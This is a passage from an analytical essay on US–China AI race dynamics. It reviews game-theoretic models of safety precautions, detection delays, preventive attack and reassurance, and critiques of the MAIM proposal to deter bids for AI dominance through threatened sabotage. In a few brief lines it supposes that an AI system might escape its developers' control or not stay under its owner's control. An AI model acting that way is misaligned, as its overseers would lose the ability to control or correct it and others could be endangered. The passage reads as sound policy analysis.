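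This explains why the two papers disagree. When the better performer always wins, a team that is almost level can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut in safety. Once luck plays a part, the same cut improves its odds only slightly, and two closely matched rivals who can see each other soon stop cutting safety. States that know only their own capability can't react to a near-tie, so luck changes their behaviour more slowly. Armstrong and his colleagues studied the case where the better performer always wins, which is where disclosure does the most harm.

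It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers are still looking for an idea that works. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the remaining work would take, and they spent heavily to finish it. Frontier AI has features of both stages. Adding compute has fairly reliably produced better models, but nobody knows exactly what is still needed to automate AI research. If that becomes clear, the race would become more decisive, and disclosures that had calmed it could start to do harm.

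The paper's historical cases fit the model only loosely. The model concerns accidents that happen when rivals skimp on precautions, but the space race after Sputnik, which the paper classes as a high-risk race between close and visible rivals, was mostly a contest for prestige and rocketry. The paper also attributes the American missile build-up of the 1960s to ignorance of how many missiles the Soviets had, but the build-up continued after satellites had corrected the estimates.

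A large gap between rivals does not always make a race safer either. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two players learn about a technology over time, partly by chance. In each period they either wait or build, and a player that builds can choose the most capable version it knows how to make or a weaker one that it understands better. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a finding from an earlier version of this work: a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Presumably a state that is far behind and finds losing intolerable would rather take a chance on an unsafe system than wait to lose. The finding suggests that a larger gap would raise the risk between two governments that each regard the other's victory as intolerable.

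### Attacking on a suspicion

In the models above, states cannot attack each other. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, adds that possibility and examines when a state will launch a preventive attack on a rival. The answer depends on whether the rival's arms programme is visible.

Suppose state A could start a programme that would make it much stronger, and state B would rather fight now than face the result. If B can see everything, A knows that starting the programme would bring an attack. That threat deters A from starting it, so B has no reason to attack.

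When B cannot see A's programme, neither side can stick to a fixed plan. If B never attacked without proof, A would be tempted to arm in secret and present B with the finished weapon. But if A were certain to arm, B would do better to attack at once. And if B were certain to attack, A would gain nothing by arming, so B would have no reason to attack. Each side therefore leaves its choice partly to chance. A sometimes arms, and B sometimes attacks without proof. Some of those attacks hit a state that had no programme. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

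This seems a better argument for visibility in AI than any of the models about safety precautions, because a country can easily suspect a rival's data centre, and the rival can easily hide what it does there. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a 2016 model by Bas and Coe showed that preventive war depends more on how soon a rival seems likely to finish arming than on whether it is arming at all. An early, vague warning might therefore be less dangerous than a late one.

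But in this argument visibility keeps the peace only because B is able and willing to attack. If B is too weak, or too afraid of nuclear retaliation, it can only watch A's programme advance. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, is meant to supply the missing threat.

### How late can detection be?

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to hold back, and each can enforce the agreement only by resuming the race. A short calculation shows how quickly each would have to notice the other cheating.

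Each country receives a payoff of c in every month that both comply. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater receives t a month. The victim responds after k months, and from then on both race and each receives p a month. The payoff t is larger than c, and c is larger than p. The monthly discount factor, d, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next month, so a payoff n months away is worth d^n times its face value.

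Complying for ever is worth c + dc + d²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − d). Cheating brings t for k months and p from then on, which adds up to

[t(1 − d^k) + p × d^k] / (1 − d)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if c ≥ t − d^k(t − p). Rearranged, the condition is

d^k ≥ (t − c)/(t − p)

For example, let t = 5, c = 3, p = 1 and d = 0.9. The right-hand side is then 2/4, or 0.5. A delay of six months is tolerable because 0.9^6 is about 0.53, but seven months is too long because 0.9^7 is about 0.48. Complying is worth a total of 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 if the response takes six months and 30.9 if it takes seven.

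These payoffs are illustrative and six months is not a real estimate, so the direction of the effects is more instructive. If cheating yields 9 a month instead of 5, the longest tolerable delay falls to two months. If a secret lead is so useful that the cheater gets 3 a month even after discovery, then p equals c and even a one-month delay is too long. The fear about automated AI research is that it could create such a lead, so that punishment may no longer hurt by the time the rival notices. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A system that reports cheating within a month but is often wrong would keep restarting the race even when both countries had complied.

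*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a similar delay in a fuller model. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the most capable AI model is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment. "Pacing" means that both firms develop at speed g, so that capability never gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The effective hazard is a single number that summarises how dangerous an all-out race would be.

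The delay, L, is the time between developing a model inside the company and deploying it publicly. A firm that secretly switches from a fraction g of full speed to full speed gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival sees anything. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot hold however short the delay, because a race is not dangerous enough to be worth avoiding. If the hazard is at or above (1 − g)α, pacing can hold however long the delay, because racing is too dangerous even for the cheater. Between these boundaries, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper one, there is a longest tolerable delay, at which a firm benefits equally from racing secretly and from pacing. The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the hazard is greater. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2,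 β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. With the paper's discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the longest tolerable delay then works out at about 0.27 units of time for a hazard of 0.75 and about 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9.

In this model, racing together is also an equilibrium however long the delay, so quick disclosure makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, could shorten the delay by tracking models before release. The players in their model are profit-maximising firms, and they say only that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

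### When faster news backfires

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written the previous month, models firms that can stop for good but cannot slow down and speed up again. Beyond a certain level of risk, each firm wants both to stop, but neither wants to go first, because the first to stop loses ground until its rival notices. The rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In the simplest version of the model, the race is guaranteed to end if the average delay is below a cutoff, although the firms still go too far, by an amount that shrinks as the delay gets shorter.

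Faster news about a rival can make a race harder to end when each firm suspects that the other might be of a kind that never stops. The firms can either stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice and follow. Faster news helps the firm that stops first, since its rival will follow sooner. But it undermines the agreed date, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, and with fast news it won't have to wait long to find out. In a worked example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. The joint stop fails once the average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped falls below about 2.3 units of time, and stopping becomes workable again only below about 0.6 units.

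This trap arises only when distrust is nearly total. In the same example, it disappears once each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is above roughly 12 per cent. Officials in Washington and Beijing distrust each other a great deal, but probably not that much, at least where both could lose everything. Still, it is easy to imagine the trap in diplomacy. If two governments agreed to halt large training runs on 1 June, and inspectors were due to report on 2 June, each would have a reason to wait for the report before halting.

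In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work) would be in each state's own interest. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause, without seeing the other's choice. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses removes that risk but slows itself down. The important variable is C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. In Armstrong's model, a disaster cannot be worse than losing to a bitter enemy, but here C has no upper limit.

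Suppose the two states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything. Putting one of the paper's sets of values into its formulas gives two thresholds for C, at about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if C is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above 8.9. Between the thresholds, each state wants to match its rival, so both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes. The paper calls this region "Trust". When capabilities are unequal, it is also possible for the leader to pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

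In the model, technological uncertainty is 1/m, the inverse of the decisiveness in Emery-Xu's model. Doubling this uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a pause becomes attractive even when a catastrophe would do much less damage.

Visibility would matter most in the region of trust, where each state needs to know what the other is doing. The model cannot show how much visibility would help, because it includes no monitoring and both states know the capability gap exactly. Roussel and colleagues conjecture, following Armstrong, that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain. Emery-Xu's results suggest that this holds only in highly decisive races. Roussel and colleagues' paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling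 for a ban on superintelligence.

### Knowing what a rival can do and what it wants

In all these models, each side fully knows the other's payoffs, except that in *Racing to Ruin* a side may suspect its rival will never stop. Real governments also have to guess what a rival would do with a lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could avert a preventive attack by persuading its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI made that easy.

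A state can send what political scientists call a costly signal, an action that requires a sacrifice only a sincere state would make. The textbook example is mobilising troops in a crisis. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance about powerful AI is much harder to signal. Let V be what a state gains by avoiding a preventive attack, and X the extra gain from using a decisive strategic advantage against its rivals. A restrained state, which does not want X, would sacrifice up to V to send a signal that prevents the attack. An aggressive state would sacrifice up to V + X. The aggressive state would therefore make any up-front sacrifice that the restrained one would, then wait until it could use its advantage.

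A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise works better, if it is larger than X. Public promises carry such a penalty, because leaders who break them lose reputation. But voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may be unable to punish a state that has outgrown them. The United States could create a more concrete penalty by housing many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest admit that this is far outside normal policy, that a loss that looks large today might look trivial to a country enriched by AI, and that an aggressive United States might take the chips back.

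Intentions also change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have power that nobody has held before. An accurate reading of a government's intentions in 2026 may be little help in predicting its successor's. The paper concerns American promises, but the same problem would apply to Chinese ones if China were ahead.

Perfect visibility of a rival's capabilities can make reassurance harder. In Patell and Guest's analysis, reassurance is most difficult when everyone is certain that the United States alone will obtain overwhelming capabilities. A rival needs less persuading if it doubts that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that the United States would use it. If satellite images and test results removed the first two doubts, reassurance would depend entirely on whether the United States would use its advantage,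 which evidence can do least to settle. Debs and Monteiro would reply that hidden programmes invite attacks based on suspicion alone. Both may be right, because visibility reassures a rival when it shows that no dangerous programme exists but alarms it when a programme is nearly finished and nobody can stop it.

Some signals also reveal more than they should. Patell and Guest suggest stricter oversight of the Pentagon's most secret programmes for weapons derived from AI, but note that announcing this oversight could lead adversaries to conclude that such weapons were coming.

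### People playing the race

Role-playing games include some of the confusion and bluffing that equations leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising that facilitators ran over four years. Players act as the leaders of states and AI companies and decide, over several turns, what to develop and how to treat their rivals.

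The facilitators reported that races were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Players also had trouble reconciling the aims of companies and governments, a difficulty that two-player models leave out.

These are the impressions of people who ran the game, and they predate the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026. Nobody set up matched sessions in which only the players' information differed. Players also risk nothing by gambling with an imaginary country. The games are useful for identifying mistakes that real officials might make, but they cannot show whether better information would have made the agreements last.

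### Two states and many companies

In ordinary AI development, companies release one model after another, and a company that falls behind usually gets another chance. A race with one finish line and one winner describes this poorly. The calculation about detection delay, with its repeated monthly payoffs, seems closer. The single finish line becomes more realistic if automated AI research lets a small lead grow too fast for rivals to catch up, or if officials believe it will.

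Armstrong and his colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) identify a critical market size above which firms race to build AI with general human-level abilities even though achieving it has a negative expected value. By that logic, an American company might keep racing because of another American company, even if Washington could see that every Chinese laboratory had stopped, and the same applies to Chinese companies. Better visibility between governments would not prevent this, but domestic regulation might.

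Emery-Xu and colleagues first assume that only the winner's precautions matter, but they also model a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. They find that states take fewer precautions in this version, at least when capabilities are unknown, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. This version is more realistic, since a dozen laboratories are testing powerful models.

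The detection-delay calculation also assumes that each country controls whether it cheats or complies. In practice a company might break an agreement without telling its government, and the other side would have to decide whether the breach was the work of a rogue laboratory or national policy. The time this takes should be included in k. If a breach took two months to notice, three to attribute and two more to answer, the total delay would be seven months, one more than the example allows.

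## Could the threat of sabotage hold the race in check?

In the calculation about detection delay, a country could punish cheating only by racing again, which would not hurt a cheater whose lead nobody could close. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a harsher punishment. They argued that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

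### The proposal

In reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that states should fear a rival's artificial superintelligence (ASI). A state that alone controlled ASI could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not the state stays in control, and they can't rely on promises about how it would use ASI.

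Rivals also have the means to interfere. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. The chips come through a fragile supply chain, and security at most AI companies is lax. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state trying to fix these weaknesses would lose much of the speed it wanted from racing.

The responses vary in severity, with covert cyber operations near the low end and open physical attacks higher up. The milder responses are also meant to warn the other side, so that it can stop before the damage gets worse.

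Several measures are supposed to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would discuss which kinds of AI work they consider intolerable, agree roughly how a confrontation would escalate, and tie any threat of sabotage to a specific security interest. They would avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that looked like preparation to race ahead. Eventually, they might verify the location of each other's chips and use AI to help inspect data centres. Deterrence is one of three parts of a larger strategy. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, lists the other two as preventing the uncontrolled spread of AI capabilities and chips, and staying competitive.

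States need to see each other's AI programmes well enough to notice a bid for dominance in time to disrupt it, and to recognise ordinary projects so that they don't attack one by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

### A forecast and a recommendation

The proposal combines two claims, which Oscar Delaney calls descriptive and normative MAIM in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The descriptive claim is that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States, or any other leader, from developing superintelligence alone. The normative claim is that governments should maintain this threat because it offers the safest likely path to superintelligence, with the United States and China advancing slowly together.

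Delaney reads the original MAIM paper as saying that MAIM is already the default state of affairs. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in TIME by the same writers, instead predicts that MAIM "will become the default regime" as countries recognise the possibility. The second version of this descriptive claim is easier to defend, because a threat that nobody has made or noticed does not deter anyone.

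Peter Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that they could not tell which claim the MAIM paper was making. In a comment beneath their article, someone who appears to be one of MAIM's authors concedes that the paper could have been clearer. The commenter says that large AI projects are vulnerable today, and that states should work to keep them vulnerable even if technology makes them smaller, more scattered or easier to protect.

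Even if the forecast is right, the recommendation could be wrong if the threats led to a nuclear war. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that MAIM sets off, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that nobody stops. The ranking depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one values a future shared with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who expects researchers to succeed without one would not.

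### Preventing an attack and answering one

Under MAIM, a state acts against a project that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas under MAD a state uses its nuclear weapons only if the other side attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such action to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, and say that critics who test MAIM against the conditions for MAD are using the wrong standard.

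Mazarr thinks this difference is the whole problem with MAIM. In his account, the superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because each knew the other could still retaliate after a first strike. MAIM reverses this logic by basing stability on a readiness to strike first.

Wildeford and Delaney made the most detailed comparison of MAIM with nuclear deterrence. They listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and argued that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

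| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Reply from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear strike is an unmistakable line | Progress is gradual, so no single event calls for a response | Fully automated AI research is a line, and vague lines can also deter |
| Incoming attacks are visible | A project may be hidden, and its abilities are hard to judge | Poor visibility endangers any race, and transparency would help |
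| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the source of an attack | The risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it |
| Retaliatory forces survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether they would | Prevention does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail, and its target can rebuild or move | AI projects are vulnerable, and protecting them would take time |
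| Weapons stay under their owner's control | AI might not | Loss of control is another reason to stop a reckless project |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet think in these terms | They will adapt, as they did to MAD |

The reply about retaliation is sound, because a state that can wreck a project in advance doesn't need forces that survive the project's completion. The reply about attribution creates a problem for another part of the theory. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use early sabotage to warn the other side that it has gone too far, and anonymous sabotage is a poor warning. If a training run fails in Texas and the company suspects its own software, Washington learns nothing about Beijing's limits.

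Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, raised an objection that goes deeper than the comparison with MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that giving up one's AI programme costs about as much as having a rival wreck it. If so, the threat should deter nobody. Suppose a state gets 0 if it holds back and W if it races and succeeds. Sabotage stops it with probability q. In that case it loses the project, which leaves it where holding back would have, and suffers a further loss, L. Racing is then worth

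(1 − q)W − qL

Holding back is better than racing only if L is greater than W(1 − q)/q. When sabotage works nine times in ten, L has to be more than a ninth of W. If L is zero, the state should race even when it will probably fail, since failing would leave it no worse off than holding back.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would apply to especially risky work, above all fully automated AI research, so a state that avoided such work could keep the rest of its AI industry. In the calculation, this makes L larger, because a racing state might lose data centres that also serve its banks and hospitals. But L is large only if the sabotage is severe, and a nuclear-armed state may doubt that anyone would dare to wreck its AI industry. A threat to delay one training run by a fortnight is easy to believe, but carrying it out would do little harm.

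### Would a lead be decisive?

Delaney argues that the size of the gap between the two countries is what counts, and that the United States would not win by crossing some finishing line a week early. When he and Wildeford wrote their critique in April 2025, they put China about six months behind. A country can live with that gap while models improve at a steady pace. But if AI systems took over the research and made several years' progress in those six months, the leader could have weapons, factories and defences that the follower had barely begun to design.

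Executives at the leading companies talk openly about this possibility. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman of OpenAI on fitting a decade of research into a year or a month. Both men's companies benefit when investors believe this, but Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably argue that a government can't base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

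There are also good reasons to doubt that the gap would grow so large. The follower might copy the leader's methods or steal its model weights, although Delaney notes that with fewer chips China could fall behind even when running the same models. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to test an AI's discoveries and factories would have to make its designs, which could take years. Mazarr also thinks that biology and strategic decision-making involve too much chance and interaction for results to improve in proportion to a machine's intelligence.

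Nuclear weapons are the other obstacle, because to dominate China completely, the United States would have to stop practically all Chinese warheads from reaching American cities. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence might not be able to do this, partly because a country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Delaney also thinks an attempt to disarm China could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon likewise expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. They are less sure themselves, and compare people guessing at a superintelligence's military options to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

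Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state achieve its aims against any opponent, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with negligible losses. The difference matters in practice because an American president who could defeat China but might lose Los Angeles would probably leave China alone.

For now, the case that nuclear arsenals would survive seems stronger than the case that AI would bring sudden dominance, at least over the months in which a government would have to decide whether to attack. But nuclear weapons do not protect a country from being overtaken economically, and a government might attack because it wrongly believed its arsenal was about to become useless. If both governments trusted their arsenals to survive, they would have less reason to fear or sabotage each other's AI projects, so MAIM would be weakest when peace was easiest to keep.

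An AI system that escaped its American developers' control could endanger China even if the United States had no significant lead. But the fear of losing control also gives the developers' own government a reason to slow down, and a foreign threat of sabotage adds to that reason only if that government is less worried than its rival.

### What do the two countries think the race is for?

MAIM assumes that Chinese leaders believe, or soon will believe, that an American superintelligence would threaten their survival. There is little public evidence that they believe this now.

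American politicians often describe AI as a contest with a winner. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire AI with general human abilities. They also cite a gentler argument for racing from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of that lead to work on safety and negotiate with China from strength. American policy has been less focused on winning than this rhetoric suggests. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

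Chinese policy puts more weight on deploying AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI devices and agents through the economy by 2027 and 2030. Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applications matter as much as the best model and open-weight models could win China lasting influence abroad. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will ever scale to superintelligence.

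Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force officers who saw Soviet missiles in barn silos would be one example.

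But some prominent Chinese companies say they are aiming for more than useful applications. DeepSeek says its purpose is to build AI with general human abilities, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The following month NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues cite that article as a point against their own view. The strategist Qi Haotian has written that each country hopes to use AI to shift the military balance in its favour. This evidence does not show that the Chinese leadership plans to reach superintelligence first. The leadership has no public plan to do so but could have a secret one, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public.

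Hendrycks and Khoja think it safest to assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. That is prudent for an American planner, but it isn't evidence of what the Politburo believes. If Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a source of growth, then MAIM is not yet in force, because they will not risk a war to stop an American laboratory.

Supporters of MAIM could try to make China more concerned about a race to superintelligence, which Delaney lists among the policies that would suit them. But Rendall and colleagues fear that the idea of a race could itself draw China into racing. If Beijing is told that whoever builds superintelligence first may rule the rest, it could threaten sabotage, start a crash programme or do both.

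### Where is the line?

A threat works better when the other side knows what will trigger it. With nuclear weapons, the trigger is an explosion or incoming missiles. But an AI project grows gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to exploit this by taking steps too small to justify a war. The state could add 10 per cent more chips, then let its AI systems run slightly longer experiments, then have fewer people check the results. Enough of these steps would take it past any sensible limit, although no single week would look very different from the one before.

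Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the limit. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation on their own. They distinguish this from AI-assisted research, in which people still direct the work. The distinction is clear in principle, but laboratories will cross the limit gradually, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably under way because AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering. Satellite images would show the same building before and after, so a foreign government would need to know how often a company's staff overruled its AI systems to tell whether it had crossed the limit.

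Their second answer is that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

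These examples show that vagueness about the limit is tolerable when both sides can see the act. A failed power grid or an aircraft over Estonia is a public event, and the only doubt is about the response. With automated research, a government may also be unsure whether anything has happened. Talks between governments could reduce the doubt about the response, but establishing what has happened would need inspection or very good spying.

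A fast takeoff is a separate difficulty. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. They answer that most projections give months to years, and that governments could set an earlier limit, with a wider margin of safety, if the faster estimates proved right. Both ranges are guesses, since nobody has seen this happen. But in whatever time they have, governments must notice the change, persuade leaders that it is real, choose a response and carry it out. American satellites took some time to find the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the dispute over it took another six years to settle. A six-month takeoff would leave governments far less time, and an earlier limit would bring more false alarms because it would catch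 more projects that would never have produced superintelligence.

### Would China strike, and would the United States yield?

Delaney put numbers on the argument. For simplicity he has the United States leading and China threatening sabotage, though he says the logic would also work the other way round. His estimates are:

- about 70 per cent that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence and nobody else has comparable AI
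- about 60 per cent that, if so, China will take action that sets American AI back by at least six months
- about 60 per cent that, if both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM is right as a forecast. These probabilities are one analyst's judgements, and small changes matter. Raising each by ten points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 per cent. His figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down, which is uncomfortably close to the chance of success.

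The main argument that China might attack is that it would want to protect its sovereignty. Most governments put their own survival first, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise Washington could make beforehand that would still bind it once it was far stronger than everyone else. In his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage adds that the superpowers had decades to develop nuclear doctrine, diplomacy and military contacts, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information.

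The argument against relying on sabotage is that the target has nuclear weapons too. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear policy review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat of nuclear retaliation to show that ambiguity can deter. If that threat has kept foreign hackers away from the American power grid, it should also make them more hesitant to attack American data centres.

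Writers also disagree about whether an attack would achieve much. Mazarr says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks computing power is so concentrated that it is relatively easy to disrupt. They may be describing attacks with different aims. Delaying the few most advanced projects for some months is a smaller task than destroying a national industry, but it leaves the victim angrier and able to try again.

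Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless, though they recall that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. Those missiles, however, were recognisable as weapons. Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already begun.

Whether Washington would yield depends partly on what it had to concede. American voters have little desire to dominate China, and they want to avoid a nuclear war. China might also offer to limit its own AI work, which would make the concessions mutual, and an American president could describe the slowdown as a safety measure. But giving in to sabotage would look weak, and Washington might assume that Beijing was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to little.

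Delaney suspects that Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, because it has no other way to compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country like Russia might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leading countries' work. An understanding between the United States and China would not remove that danger, and Russia might see both countries as threats if they advanced together.

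### Would the danger exist without MAIM?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warned that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Mazarr quotes their fear of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's AI programme with an intensity close to paranoia. (The KGB officers counting lit windows in London come to mind.)

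Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total power is coercive and that defending against it is not. This is convincing if there really is such a bid, but less so when a company is training a model for paying customers and a foreign government only suspects where the work will lead.

MAIM's defenders answer the warning about premature attacks by saying that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. MAIM should therefore be judged against the same race without MAIM's agreed limits, gradual escalation and inspections.

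I think this answer is partly right. Without relying on MAIM, Brundage describes much the same temptation to strike, so critics can't blame the proposal for all of the risk of war. Not discussing sabotage also wouldn't stop intelligence agencies from preparing for it.

But adopting the threat as policy could make the danger worse. A government that intends to use sabotage has to look for weaknesses and make plans in peacetime. Its rival may discover some of this work and be unable to tell whether it is a plan for emergencies or the start of an attack. MAIM also depends on keeping AI projects exposed, and some of its supporters would even leave laboratories less than fully secure. Exposed data centres give each side a reason to attack first, like bombers crowded onto two airfields. The target also has a reason to hurry because, as Mazarr points out, a country that reaches superintelligence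 before it is attacked may be able to prevent the attack.

The comparison with an unmanaged race also leaves out other ways of managing one. Governments could discuss limits, exchange information and inspect each other's data centres without threatening sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that they would. Their best argument is that wary states will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and that a voluntary halt is worth little if nobody can enforce it. The Cold War supports this only in part. Fear did push the superpowers to negotiate, but by the time they agreed to tolerate each other's satellites in 1972, both had missiles that could survive an attack, so being watched no longer put their deterrents at risk. Under MAIM, each side would have to accept observation knowing that its purpose was to make sabotage possible.

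### Later proposals

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, starts with the United States and China promising not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits these promises would be weak on their own. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. It would protect its AI industry by fortifying some facilities and dispersing or hiding others. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making the AI industry more resilient. It draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry and aims to deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

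Resilience should make a surprise attack less attractive, which is an advantage over MAIM, but it could also make the rival's programme harder to see. Mazarr wants the fullest possible knowledge of Chinese AI while concealing parts of the American industry, and if China did the same, both countries would know less. In the Cold War, hidden submarines were acceptable because treaties limited their number and satellites could count them under construction. Scattered computing sites would need similar limits and monitoring, or each side would have to trust its own defences enough to tolerate what the other was hiding.

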